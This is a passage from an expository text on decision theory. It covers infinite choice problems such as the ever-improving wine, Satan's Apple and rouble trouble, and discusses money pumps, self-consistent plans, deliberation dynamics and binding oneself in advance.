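The wine, the roubles and the apple differ in how one choice affects the next, but all three problems contain a series of plans in which each plan is better than the one before, and the series leads to a plan that is worse than all of them. Bartha, Barker and Hájek call this "discontinuity at infinity" in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*. It arises, roughly, when plausible principles seem to support each of an infinite series of choices, and the series converges to a choice whose utility is much lower than the limit of the utilities of the choices in the series.

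This definition relies on a sense in which plans can converge, as numbers do. A series of plans converges to a limit plan if, for each step, all the plans after some point in the series make the same choice at that step as the limit plan. In the wine problem, the plans to drink in year 51, year 52 and every later year all involve waiting in year 50. The same is true of any other year, so the plans converge to waiting every year, which means never drinking. The plans' values converge to 1, but never drinking is worth 0.

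Two plans are close in this sense if they take a long time to diverge. Drinking in year one million is close to never drinking, even though only one of these plans ends with a glass of excellent wine, because the owner behaves identically under both for 999,999 years.

### The burnt roubles

"Rouble trouble" has the same structure. Arntzenius and colleagues adapted it from a puzzle that Arntzenius and Barrett published in 1999. Donald pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars to receive its offers, each of which adds a net nine roubles to his pile. If a dollar buys 100 roubles, he will be in profit after just over eleven million offers. He accepts every offer, burning his lowest-numbered rouble each time, and has no roubles left at 1:00.

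Donald protests, correctly, that he burned only one rouble in ten and that his pile kept growing. The number of roubles he holds grows without limit before 1:00 but is 0 at 1:00.

Suppose he had instead burned the highest-numbered rouble he held each time, so that he burned roubles 10, 20, 30 and so on. After each offer he would have had as many roubles as in the original case, but at 1:00 he would still have had roubles 1 to 9, 11 to 19, and infinitely many others. The number of roubles he has after each offer therefore does not determine what he has at the end.

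### Bets that are each worth taking

Discontinuity at infinity can also occur when chance is involved. Arntzenius and colleagues describe McGee's 1999 puzzle, in which Ivan tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers Bill Gates an endless list of bets. On bet 1, Bill gains $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and loses $1 if tails never comes. On bet 2, he loses $4 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and gains $9 if it comes on toss 2. On bet 3, he loses $10 if it comes on toss 2 and gains $21 if it comes on toss 3. Each bet is void in all other cases, and the stakes keep growing in the same way.

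Bet 1 has an expected value of $1.50, bet 2 is worth −$4 × 1/2 + $9 × 1/4 = $0.25, and each later bet is worth half as much as the one before. The first n bets therefore have a total expected value of $2 − $1/2ⁿ. But if Bill takes every bet, he is certain to lose $1. If the first tails comes on toss 2, for example, he gains $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3.

If he takes only the first ten bets, he will lose $1 with probability 511/512, but he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069. With each further bet, the chance of a big win roughly halves and the size of the win roughly doubles, so the expected value stays close to $2. But if he takes every bet, he has no chance of a big win.

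| Problem | nth plan | Its value | Limit plan | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded wine | Drink in year n | 1 − 1/n | Never drink | 0 |
| Apple | Take the first n pieces | 1 − 1/2ⁿ | Take every piece | −9 |
| Roubles | Accept the first n offers | 9n roubles | Accept every offer | 0 roubles |
| Coin bets | Take the first n bets | $2 − $1/2ⁿ | Take every bet | −$1 |

Many endless problems have no such drop. In an example from UCLA's *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, someone watches a fair coin being tossed and may stop after any toss to receive the proportion of heads so far. If she never stops, she receives 1/2, the value the proportion approaches (with probability 1) as the tosses go on. The wine problem would have no drop either if the owner valued an unopened bottle at 1, perhaps because she enjoyed owning it. Never drinking would then be her best plan, and she would carry it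 out by waiting every year.

### Preferences that lead back to their starting point

Johan Gustafsson illustrates the ordinary money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a job candidate who has cyclic preferences. She prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. She starts with A, and a dean lets her swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 for each swap. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

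Bartha and colleagues find a similar pattern in deferral problems and call it transfinite intransitivity. An agent's preferences are transfinitely intransitive if an endless series of options x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on converges to an option x, and she prefers x₁ to x and each later option in the series to the one before it. For the wine owner, x is never drinking, x₁ is drinking in year two, x₂ is drinking in year three, and so on. For Eve, x is taking every piece, x₁ is taking only the first, x₂ is taking the first two, and so on.

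Neither decision-maker has cyclic preferences. The wine owner can rank all her plans on a single scale, with never drinking at 0 and drinking in year 100 at 0.99, and she never prefers a lower plan to a higher one. The series of plans returns to never drinking only because never drinking is its limit.

This could not happen if utility were continuous, meaning that plans close enough to x always had utilities close to that of x. The utilities of x₁, x₂ and so on would then converge to the utility of x, which is impossible because they start above it and keep rising.

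Bartha and colleagues also prove a partial converse. It assumes that the utilities of the options near any given option approach a single finite number, along with a technical condition that all their examples meet. Preferences are then transfinitely intransitive if and only if some option x satisfies two conditions:

- The utility of x is lower than the level that the utilities of nearby options approach.
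- However close to x we look, there are options whose utilities are still below that level.

The second condition is needed because a sudden drop at infinity is not enough. Suppose the wine reached a value of 1 in year ten and stayed there for ever. Never drinking it would still be worth 0, so the drop would remain, but from year ten onwards the owner would have no reason to wait. The ever-better wine never reaches 1 but keeps getting closer, so whatever year she considers, a later one is better.

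This theorem does not apply to the apple, because the utilities of plans close to "take every piece" do not approach a single number. Taking only the first thousand pieces and taking every piece except the thousandth are both close to taking them all, but the first plan is worth almost 1 and the second about −9. Bartha and colleagues know of no simple general test for cases like this, but Eve's preferences clearly fit the definition, because the plans to take the first n pieces form the required series.

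### A money pump with infinitely many trades

A merchant could exploit the wine owner much as the dean exploits the candidate. Suppose that before year one she has a contract under which the merchant keeps her bottle and never serves it. At noon he offers to add a clause promising to serve it in year two. This is worth 1/2 to her, so she gladly pays a fee worth 1/4. At 12:30 he offers to change the year to three, which is worth another 1/6, for a fee of 1/12. He makes further offers at shorter and shorter intervals, always charging half what the change is worth. By 1:00 he has crossed out every year he wrote down. She is back to a contract that gives her no wine, and she has paid fees worth 1/2.

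Unlike the candidate, who is $60 worse off after three trades, the owner is better off after any finite number of trades. When the contract promises her the wine in year 100, for example, she has a wine worth 0.99 and has paid 0.495. She loses only if the trading never stops. If she foresees that she will accept every later change, she also has a good reason to refuse the current one, because a year the merchant will cross out is worth nothing to her.

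In the no-influence case, foresight does not protect Eve. Suppose Satan charges her half of what each piece is worth. Buying any one piece still leaves her better off, whatever other pieces she buys. But if she buys them all, she pays 1/2, loses Eden and ends up with −9.5. Buying nothing would have left her with 0.

Money pump arguments imply that anyone open to such a loss has irrational preferences, including the wine owner and Eve. But the wine owner merely prefers better wine to worse, and Eve prefers more apple to less and cares most about staying in Eden. Bartha and colleagues consider several ways a rational agent might avoid the loss, especially binding and deliberational dynamics, in which she revises her predictions of her own choices as she deliberates. They conclude that if these solutions fail, money pump arguments are invalid, because someone can be open to a money pump without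 having irrational preferences.

A defender of money-pump arguments could reply that a money pump reveals a fault in someone's preferences only if it works in finitely many trades. Such arguments would then still count against the candidate's preferences, but not against the wine owner's. This restriction has some basis, since the owner profits from every finite series of trades. But the defender would have to explain why a guaranteed loss is evidence of irrationality when it takes three trades but not when it takes infinitely many.

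Arntzenius and colleagues accept a similar restriction for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent finds favourable individually but that together guarantee her a loss. They hold that Dutch book arguments fail when there are infinitely many bets. If Bill must choose all his bets at once, he need not take every favourable one and can choose a combination he likes, such as the first ten. Ivan's list is then no evidence that Bill's preferences are faulty.

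### Thrifty and equalizing plans

In *How to Gamble If You Must*, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed that a plan is optimal if and only if it is "thrifty" and "equalizing". *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (Sudderth, 1972) restated this result within standard probability theory. According to *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Karatzas and Sudderth, 2010), it holds "in great generality".

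These conditions depend on the agent's prospect, which is what she has already collected plus the least upper bound of what she could still collect. While the wine owner has a full bottle, her prospect is 0 + 1 = 1. An agent cannot expect to raise her prospect by any action, because it already allows for the best she could do, but she can lower it by acting badly. A plan is thrifty if none of its steps lowers her prospect. It is equalizing if she eventually collects all that remains of her prospect.

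The lecture notes *Thrifty and equalizing policies* (2023) prove the result by comparing three numbers. V* is the agent's prospect at the start, Λ is the level that her prospect approaches as she follows the plan, and V is what the plan is actually worth. V* is at least as large as Λ, and Λ is at least as large as V. A plan is thrifty if V* = Λ, equalizing if Λ = V, and optimal if V* = V, which requires both. If a plan is not optimal, its shortfall has two parts:

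V* − V = (V* − Λ) + (Λ − V)

Here V* − Λ is what the agent loses by lowering her prospect, and Λ − V is what she never collects.

| Plan | V* | Λ | V | Lost from prospect | Never collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for ever with the bounded wine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drink the bounded wine in year n | 1 | 1 − 1/n | 1 − 1/n | 1/n | 0 |
| Take every piece of apple | 1 | 1 | −9 | 0 | 10 |
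| Take the first n pieces of apple | 1 | 1 − 1/2ⁿ | 1 − 1/2ⁿ | 1/2ⁿ | 0 |

Waiting for ever is thrifty, because an owner with a full bottle can still get as close to 1 as she likes, however late it is. But if she waits for ever, she collects nothing. If she drinks in year n, she collects the wine's value but gives up the chance to drink it when it is better, so her prospect falls by 1/n.

The lecture notes assume that rewards are never negative. To allow for Eve's penalty, we can define her prospect as the least upper bound of the totals she could still end up with. The comparison of the three numbers still works, because no plan can be worth more than that bound. If Eve has taken every piece so far, her prospect is 1, since she can still take many more and then stop. Refusing piece k permanently lowers her prospect by 1/2ᵏ. So the only thrifty plan is to take every piece, and it leaves her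 10 short.

In these problems, an agent can avoid lowering her prospect at every step. If she always avoids it, which may seem obviously right, she never drinks the wine or she loses Eden. The owner can get a wine worth 0.99 only if she gives up 0.01 of her prospect. When she compares drinking now with waiting, she correctly sees that drinking would lower her prospect, but she overlooks that she must eventually drink to get any value from the wine.

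A deadline removes this conflict. If the bounded wine turns to vinegar after year ten, the owner's prospect is 0.9 from the start and stays there while she waits. She collects all of it by drinking in year ten. Her plan is both thrifty and equalizing, so it is optimal.

Economists use a similar pair of conditions. Karatzas and Sudderth note that in many economic models an optimal plan must satisfy an Euler equation and a transversality condition. Roughly, the Euler equation means that a consumer cannot gain by moving a little spending from one period to the next. The transversality condition rules out plans in which she saves too much for ever and never enjoys the benefit.

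### Nearly optimal plans

Although the wine owner has no optimal plan, she can come as close to 1 as she likes. For any margin ε above 0, some plan exceeds 1 − ε, because 1 is the smallest number that none of her plans exceeds. To come within a billionth of the bound, she can drink the wine in year one billion. Eve can do the same by taking the first thirty pieces of apple, because the pieces shrink quickly.

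Sudderth found necessary and sufficient conditions for nearly optimal strategies, which Dubins and Savage had not covered in their book. Dividing the shortfall into two parts shows what these conditions involve in the wine problem. The owner cannot avoid a loss altogether, so she has to accept a small one by drinking the wine while it is still improving.

Nearly optimal plans also exist in a large class of problems involving chance. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) states a theorem of Ornstein's about an agent trying to reach a target in a Markov decision process whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any margin above zero, one rule brings her probability of success within that margin of the least upper bound, whichever state she starts in. She can follow it without memory, choosing each action from her current state alone.

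The woman in Hell who receives the devil's offer can use such a rule if she doesn't mind waiting. Her chance of winning on day n is n/(n + 1), so the least upper bound is 1. If she accepts a chance within 0.001 of that bound, she can wait until day 999 and then play. If she receives the offer after day 999, she should play at once. Either way, her chance of winning is at least 0.999.

More complicated decision problems can have the same pattern of values. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (2026) describes a decision process in which the nth of a series of strategies is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, as much as the first n pieces of apple, and no strategy is worth 1. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) includes an example in which the agent has an optimal strategy for reaching any threshold below 1, but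 no strategy that maximises her expected payoff.

Although nearly optimal plans exist, the wine owner still has to decide which margin to accept. If she chooses a smaller margin every time she is due to drink, she will never drink the wine.

If the wine's value has no upper bound, none of her plans is nearly optimal in this sense. The shortfall also can no longer be divided into two parts, because V* is infinite and every plan to drink falls infinitely short of it.

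## What an agent that predicts its own choices can do

If the wine owner uses the merchant's form, she only has to choose a plan, but if she keeps the bottle at home, she also has to carry the plan out. If she knows herself well, she can predict that she would not carry out some plans, and so rule them out.

In an example from *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023), Alice chooses in each of two weeks and may have different preferences in the second. To account for her predicted later choice when she makes the first one, economists often treat her two selves as players in a game and solve it by backward induction, starting with the later self.

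The wine owner's selves all want the same thing, but the method still applies. A plan is self-consistent if each choice in it is best for the agent at that step, given what the plan has her do later. This must hold even at steps she won't reach if she follows the plan, because what she would do there determines the value of continuing. If the bounded wine turns to vinegar after year ten, the plan to wait until year ten and then drink is self-consistent.

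### The one-step deviation test

A plan passes the test for self-consistency if the agent cannot do better by changing any single choice and keeping the rest of the plan the same. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces this test to work that David Blackwell published in 1965. The owner of the ten-year bottle can drink or wait in each of ten years, so she has 1,024 complete plans, but testing any one of them requires checking only ten changes.

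A plan that passes might still be worse than one that differs from it in several places. Ray proves that this cannot happen if events in the distant future make little difference and if the agent's ranking of two courses of events stays the same when she reaches the point where they part. His proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a plan passes the test but some other plan beats it by an amount 2ε.
2. Since the distant future matters little, the agent can copy the better plan for a finite number of steps, return to her original plan, and still be at least ε ahead.
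3. After the last step she copied, she follows the original plan. Copying that step was therefore a single change, which cannot have helped, so she can undo it without loss.
4. The step before it is now the last one she copied, so she can undo that too, and so on back to the start. She is then following her original plan and is still ε ahead of it, which is impossible.

The requirement about the distant future is called continuity at infinity. It holds when the largest possible difference in value between courses of events that are identical up to step t shrinks to zero as t grows (Manea 2016, *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*). According to He and Sun (2020), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1983 that games with infinitely many stages and finitely many actions have a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are continuous at infinity. For a single agent, this kind of equilibrium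 is close to a self-consistent plan, but it also rules out improvements that require several changes.

The wine owner has only two actions each year, but her problem is not continuous at infinity, because she may still get almost 1 or nothing however long she has waited. Eve's problem is not continuous at infinity either, because two courses of events can agree on the first million pieces and still differ in value by 10.

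Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, give an example of a poor plan that passes the test. Two players with identical payoffs take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and the first player moves at odd-numbered steps. If the first player stops at step t, each loses 1/t. If the second player stops at step t, each gains 1/t. If neither ever stops, each gets 1. Suppose the first player always continues and the second always stops, so the game ends at step 2 and each gets 1/2. If the second player continues once and then goes back to stopping, the game ends at step 4 and each gets only 1/4. Neither player can gain by changing a single choice, but the second player could get 1 by never stopping.

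Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that a weaker condition than continuity at infinity is enough to prevent this. Roughly, the limit of a converging series of outcomes may be worse than the level the series approaches, but not better. The ever-better wine meets this condition because never drinking it is worse than drinking it late. Any plan for the wine that passed the one-step test would therefore be optimal. Since no plan is optimal, every plan must fail the test at some point.

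Satan's Apple does not meet the condition. As n grows, the plans in which Eve refuses the first n pieces and takes all the rest converge to the plan of taking nothing. Taking nothing is worth 0, but Eve loses Eden under each of the other plans, so each is worth less than −9. In this problem, a plan can therefore pass the test and still be disastrous.

### Why every plan for the wine fails

We can also find the failure directly. Suppose the owner has a full bottle in year t, where t is at least two. Waiting is better than drinking if she will drink in some later year and worse if she never will, so drinking in year t is best exactly when she would never drink later.

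Suppose a self-consistent plan has her drink in year t. Then it cannot have her drink in year t + 1 or any later year. But drinking in year t + 1 is best, since she would not drink after that, so the plan should have her drink then, which is a contradiction. Suppose instead that the plan never has her drink from year two on. Then drinking in year two is best, which is also a contradiction. So no plan for the wine is self-consistent.

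| Plan | Year in which it fails | Value of following it then | Value after one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink in year 100, but never later | 101 | 0 | 0.9901 |
| Drink in year 100 or any later year | 100 | 0.99 | 0.9901 |
| Never drink | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The philosopher Stephen Yablo devised a paradox about truth that has the same form. Each sentence in an endless list reads "All the later sentences are untrue." If any sentence is true, the next one must be untrue. But all the sentences after that one are untrue too, so it must also be true. If no sentence is true, then every sentence should be true, because all the sentences after it are untrue.

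An owner who mispredicts her own choices can still get a good glass. In the earlier example, an owner drank in year 32 because she saw a one in a thousand chance that she would never drink if she waited another year. Had she waited, she would have had even more reason to drink in year 33, and would have done so. Her fear was unfounded, but without it she would have waited. No owner can both predict all her choices correctly and make the best choice every year given those predictions.

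### Choosing at random does not help

In rock, paper, scissors, players reach an equilibrium only by choosing at random. The wine owner could likewise drink the wine with some probability each year. Such a plan is self-consistent only if every act she gives a positive probability is at least as good as the alternative.

Let yₙ be the value of drinking in year n, and Vₙ the expected value of following the plan from year n with a full bottle. If drinking and waiting differ in value, she must choose the better one, and if they are equal, any mix of them has the same value. So Vₙ is the larger of yₙ and Vₙ₊₁, and is therefore at least as large as yₙ, yₙ₊₁ and every later term. These terms get arbitrarily close to 1, so Vₙ must be at least 1. But she gets less than 1 whatever year chance selects, so no random plan is self-consistent either.

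With the unbounded wine, Vₙ would have to be infinite. This is possible if, for example, she drinks in year 2 with probability 1/2, in year 4 with probability 1/4, in year 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, because each of these infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to her expected value. But if waiting has infinite expected value every year, it is always better than drinking, so a self-consistent plan would have her wait every year and get 0.

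### Eve's self-consistent plans

In the no-influence case, taking piece n adds 1/2ⁿ to Eve's total whatever she does later, so any self-consistent plan must have her take every piece with certainty. This plan also passes the one-step test, since refusing any one piece would leave her with less than −9. It is therefore her only self-consistent plan, and she loses Eden by following it. To do better, she would have to refuse all but finitely many pieces, which means changing infinitely many choices. Fred, whom Arntzenius and colleagues imagine saying "0" every time, has a plan with the same defect, since changing any single answer to "1" would not win him the prize.

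Eve has more self-consistent plans if her later choices may depend on her earlier ones. Suppose she plans to take the first million pieces and then stop, but to take every remaining piece if she ever goes past a million. This plan passes the test in every situation she could face:

- During the first million pieces, her choice about one piece does not affect what she does later, so she gains by taking it.
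- After the first million, if she has stopped as planned, taking one more piece would lead her to take all the rest. She would gain a sliver of apple and lose Eden, so she should refuse.
- If she has already gone past a million, she will take infinitely many pieces whatever she does about the next one, so she gains by taking it.

If she follows this plan, she keeps Eden and eats almost the whole apple. But the same argument works for any other number of pieces, including zero. The plan "Take nothing, and take everything if I ever take a piece" is also self-consistent, and it leaves her with no apple. Self-consistency now rules out too few plans to tell her when to stop.

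Eve would also be unlikely to carry out her threat. After taking piece 1,000,001, she still has her place in Eden and can refuse the rest. Taking each remaining piece is best for her only if she is going to take infinitely many others anyway, and she could do far better by stopping at two million.

In 1996, Narayana Kocherlakota proposed the reconsideration-proof equilibrium, which addresses threats of this kind. *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (Nozawa, 2015) describes it as a refinement of subgame-perfect equilibrium for endless problems in which time inconsistency matters. Roughly, an agent will not punish herself for a past lapse if she can start again with a better plan. Eve could always start again, so she has little reason to believe her own threat. But if she can reconsider, she will also reconsider stopping at a million, because she would do better to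 stop at two million.

The threat is more believable as a prediction. Someone who has given up smoking may know from experience that one cigarette would lead to a packet a day. If Eve knows something similar about herself, she has an excellent reason not to go past a million. But she cannot acquire this trait just by making a plan. The trait would also be dangerous if she were prone to accidents, because she would lose Eden if she slipped even once after the first million.

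### Acting rationally at each step but not at every step

Bacon (2011), in *A paradox for supertask decision makers*, describes two puzzles in which an agent can respond rationally to any one of infinitely many choices but not to all of them. A supertask is an infinite series of acts that someone completes in a finite time, as Eve does.

In one puzzle, both players of a game have winning strategies, but they cannot both carry them out. Suppose Ann and Ben play rounds at one minute, half a minute, a quarter of a minute after noon, and so on, so that there is no first round. In each round, both players show heads or tails. Ann wins if they match, and Ben wins otherwise.

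Ann sorts all the sequences Ben might play into groups, putting two sequences together if they agree in every round before some point. The axiom of choice lets her select one sequence from each group. Before any round, she has seen enough of Ben's moves to know which group his sequence is in, so she plays that round's move from the sequence she selected for that group. She will match him in all but finitely many rounds. But Ben knows her selections and has seen the same moves, so he can work out what she will show, show the reverse, and win every round. Either of them can follow their strategy if the other does something else, but they can't both do so, because Ann would then win infinitely many rounds and also lose every round.

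*Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox* (Bacon 2020) gives a clearer version of the other puzzle, called Yablo's Button. Time has no beginning, and each day a man may press a button. The first press gives him a chocolate, and any later press gives him a painful shock. A display shows him whether anyone has pressed it before. It seems he should press the button if nobody has pressed it and otherwise leave it alone.

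He cannot do this every day. If he never presses it, he passes up a chocolate every day. If he rightly presses it on some day, nobody has pressed it before. But nobody had pressed it before the previous day either, so he should have pressed it then.

If a person ought to do only what she can do, it cannot be true that the man ought to respond correctly on every day. Yet for each day alone, it still seems true that he ought to. An "ought" that holds at each step therefore need not hold for all the steps together. The wine owner's problem is much the same, except that the man should press exactly when there has been no earlier press, while she should drink exactly when she would not drink later. Eve's position is different because she can take every piece, so she cannot excuse ignoring the advice on the grounds that it is impossible to follow.

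In 2011 Bacon held that the button does not rule out rational beings altogether, because someone who never faces the whole series can still be disposed to choose correctly on any given day. In his later paper he uses a result by the philosopher Kit Fine to raise a difficulty. Suppose that, for every day, the man would press the button if he were in this situation and nobody had pressed it before. Given some plausible principles about "if ... would" statements, this conflicts with the assumption that he could be in the situation and have declined on every day up to some point. Bacon responds by weakening the logic of such statements. If we keep the stronger logic, the problem is with the disposition itself, even for someone who never faces the button.

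### Revising predictions while deliberating

So far Eve's predictions have come from a finished plan. Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation instead lets an agent revise her predictions while she is still deciding. Pacuit explains in *Models of Strategic Reasoning* that calculating expected utilities can itself give her information about what she will do. She uses this information to update her probabilities, then calculates again. She can settle on an act only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that further deliberation would not change her probabilities.

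Bartha, Barker and Hájek apply this theory to a simpler apple problem, in which Eve can take no more pieces once she refuses one, and loses Eden only if she takes them all. For each piece n, let qₙ be her probability of taking it if she has taken all the earlier ones. She revises these probabilities by the replicator dynamics, a rule that multiplies each act's probability by its expected utility, then divides by the average expected utility of her acts, weighted by their current probabilities. The rule requires positive utilities, so we add 10 to all of Eve's, which doesn't change her preferences.

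Suppose Eve gives herself an even chance of taking piece 1. She thinks that if she takes it, she will stop there with probability 0.9 and take every other piece with probability 0.1. On the new scale, refusing is worth 10, and taking is worth 0.9 × 10.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.55. The average is 9.775, so her probability of taking piece 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 9.55/9.775, or about 0.488. She also revises her probabilities for the later pieces, which changes the value of taking piece 1, and then calculates again.

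Bartha and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium every qₙ is either 0 or 1. Their proof considers how quickly her chances of refusing shrink from piece to piece:

- If these chances add up to infinity, as they do if she has a one in ten chance of refusing every piece, she is certain to stop eventually. Taking the next piece is then always better, so any probability between 0 and 1 will rise.
- If they have a finite sum, she becomes almost certain, far enough along, that she will take all the rest. Refusing is then better, so any probability between 0 and 1 will fall. In an equilibrium, she must therefore be certain of taking every piece beyond some point. Now consider the last earlier piece about which she is unsure. She is certain either that she will stop after it, which makes taking it better, or that she will never stop, which makes refusing it better. Either way, her probability will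 change.

So in equilibrium, Eve is certain what she would do at every piece. But this does not explain how she could reach an equilibrium. If her probability of taking a piece is between 0 and 1, each revision multiplies it by a positive number and leaves some chance of either choice. She may approach certainty, but she will not reach it in finitely many revisions.

The equilibria also do not identify a sensible place to stop. If Eve starts certain that she will take 99 pieces and refuse the hundredth, she will stay certain. The same is true if she starts certain that she will refuse the first piece or that she will take them all. The rule cannot change a probability of 0 or 1, even when her calculations favour a different choice.

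Such a conflict always arises somewhere, because the simpler apple has the same structure as the wine. Refusing a piece is best exactly when she would take all the later ones, so she has no self-consistent plan. If she is certain that she would refuse both piece 100 and piece 101, she should take piece 100. If she is certain that she would refuse piece 100 but take every piece after it, she should refuse piece 101. In each case, even the slightest doubt about what she would do with that piece would grow as she deliberated.

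*Dynamic Deliberation* (1993) sets a stricter standard, that a rule must "seek the good". Such a rule may raise an act's probability only if the act is better than the agent's present state of indecision, and it must raise the combined probability of all better acts. The replicator dynamics violates the second requirement when a better act has probability 0. A rule that always met both requirements would stop only at a self-consistent plan, so Eve would never finish deliberating in the simpler apple problem.

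## Binding oneself in advance

Eve cannot settle on a stopping place just by predicting her own choices, because she will be free to reconsider at the next piece. She could give up that freedom by binding herself, which means irrevocably fixing her future choices in advance. If she binds herself at the start to take only the first million pieces, she never has to decide whether to take piece 1,000,001, and she stays in Eden with almost the whole apple.

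Arntzenius and colleagues conclude from this that perfectly rational people may come to ruin because they cannot bind themselves. In the no-influence case, Eve ends up with −9 if she cannot bind herself, and with more than 0.999999 if she binds herself to taking only the first twenty pieces. She should therefore be willing to give up almost 10 for the ability to bind herself, which is nearly as much as her place in Eden is worth to her.

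An agent facing one of these problems would almost certainly benefit from being able to bind herself in advance. Whether she is perfectly rational without that ability depends on whether only single choices can be irrational, which is disputed. Arntzenius and colleagues think it is a mistake to solve the puzzles by adding special conditions to the meaning of rationality.

Eve wants to be bound for a different reason than Ulysses. He needs the ropes because hearing the Sirens will change what he wants, and he will then want to be untied. Eve ranks the outcomes the same way before the first piece and after the millionth. If she has bound herself to stop at a million, she would like to raise the limit by one when she reaches it. But she would not want to remove it, because she would then take every piece and lose Eden.

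### There is no best plan to bind oneself to

If Eve can bind herself to any series of later choices, she can avoid ruin, but she still has no best plan to choose, much as no selection of pieces is best in the all-at-once version.

Meacham considers a version in which Satan offers Eve the chance to bind herself each time he offers a piece, so she also has to decide when to do it. He notes that standard decision theory then no longer requires the choices that lead to disaster, although it still permits them. For example, if Eve is sure at each piece that she will bind herself at the next one, taking this piece and binding herself later seems as good as binding herself now, so she may wait. If she waits every time, she eats the whole apple. Her problem resembles the wine owner's, with binding in place of drinking. She avoids it if Satan offers her the chance to bind herself only once, before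 piece 1.

### How reliable the binding must be

Jamie Dreier's point about refusing a piece, which Arntzenius and colleagues report, also applies to binding. Suppose Eve binds herself to take no more pieces, but at each later piece there is an independent chance p that the binding fails and she takes it. Her chance of taking none of the next k pieces is (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is one in ten million, this is about 0.37 for the next ten million pieces and about 0.00005 for the next hundred million. It approaches 0 as k grows, so the probability that she never takes another piece is 0.

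The same calculation applies after every slip, so for any given piece, the probability that she takes it and never slips again is 0. Because the pieces can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, these probabilities add up to 0, and the probability that she slips only finitely often is also 0. She therefore takes infinitely many pieces with probability 1. A smaller p would make the slips rarer, but she would still lose Eden as long as p stayed the same from piece to piece.

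A binding with a much larger chance of failure could be better for her. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of failing, in which case she takes every piece, and otherwise holds for ever. If she has bound herself to take the first twenty pieces, her expected utility is about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−9) = 0.9. A separate risk at each piece would also be acceptable if it shrank fast enough. If the risk began at p and halved with every piece, the expected number of slips would be p + p/2 + p/4 and so on, which adds up to 2p, so the probability of infinitely many slips would be 0.

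The wine owner can manage with a much less reliable binding than Eve, because she has to succeed only once, while Eve has to refuse all but finitely many pieces. Suppose the wine owner commits herself to drinking in year 100, but in that year and every later one she has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing. After six such years, the chance that she still has a full bottle is one in a million.

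It may also be hard for a person to bind herself at all. Pruss (2023), in *Binding and small probabilities*, thinks that binding oneself to a strategy seems a good way to handle Satan's apple, but he describes a deal in which doing so would require brainwashing. A woman ignores all probabilities below some small number ε. An event E has probability 2ε, and someone has rolled a fair die. If she accepts the deal, she pays ε cents if E has not happened, and if E has happened she must either pay a dollar or gamble. The gamble gives her a dollar if the die shows 1 to 4, and a year of torture if it shows 5 or 6.

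Suppose she considers in advance the strategy of accepting the deal and gambling if E has happened. The probability of torture is 2ε × 1/3, which is below ε, so she ignores it. The probability of winning a dollar is 2ε × 2/3, which is above ε, so she counts it. The strategy therefore seems worth slightly more than rejecting the deal, and she should bind herself to it. But if E has happened, she must accept a one-in-three chance of torture for about $1.67.

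The mistake comes largely from ignoring small probabilities, since anyone who takes them into account will reject the deal. But the case also shows that binding oneself to a plan helps only if the plan is good. Eve would need far less willpower to keep to her plan, because if she stops at a million pieces, the next piece she gives up is much smaller than an atom.

### Extra options or extra willpower

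Meacham distinguishes two senses of the ability to bind oneself. In the first, the agent has extra options. He pictures her choices as a tree that branches at each decision. At every branching point he adds one act for each comprehensive strategy, and that act leads to the outcome she would have reached by following the strategy. By choosing it, she in effect skips to the end of the tree. In the second sense, she has enough willpower to carry out whatever she plans, but no extra options.

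He argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must have the extra options in mind, because willpower would not help an agent who follows standard decision theory. Suppose Eve has an iron will and plans to stop at a million pieces. Standard theory still requires her to take piece 1,000,001, so she can carry out her plan only by violating the theory. If she follows it, she takes every piece, just as she would without willpower.

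Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that someone might form a plan and make herself into a person who will follow it without reflection. When she reaches piece 1,000,001, she no longer compares taking it with refusing it. This sounds like willpower, but it can also count as an extra option, because she changes herself by an act at the start.

### Does lacking the ability excuse the theory?

Meacham traces the thesis to a principle about decision theories, and Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that it captures their position. According to this Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Eve's loss of Eden would then be no objection to standard decision theory.

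He shows that the principle would also affect the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists. In Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor, evidential theorists usually leave with $1 million and causal theorists with $1,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper phrased the resulting challenge to causal theorists as "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?"

Gibbard and Harper replied with a variant in which both boxes are transparent. An agent who can see the contents learns nothing more about them from her choice, so evidential and causal theorists both take both boxes. The predictor expects this and leaves the first box empty, so they get only $1,000. Someone who would take just the first box, whatever she saw in it, would usually get $1 million. So if being poorer counts against causal theory, it should count against evidential theory too.

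The Binding Principle would undermine this reply. Before seeing the contents, an evidential theorist who could bind herself would commit to taking only the first box, because this commitment would be good evidence that the predictor had put $1 million in it. So, according to the principle, being poor when she cannot bind herself would not count against her theory.

Causal theorists cannot always blame a poor result in Newcomb's problem on being unable to bind themselves. If the predictor made his prediction before the agent was born, a causal theorist knows that binding herself to take one box cannot affect what is in it. So even if she can bind herself, she takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

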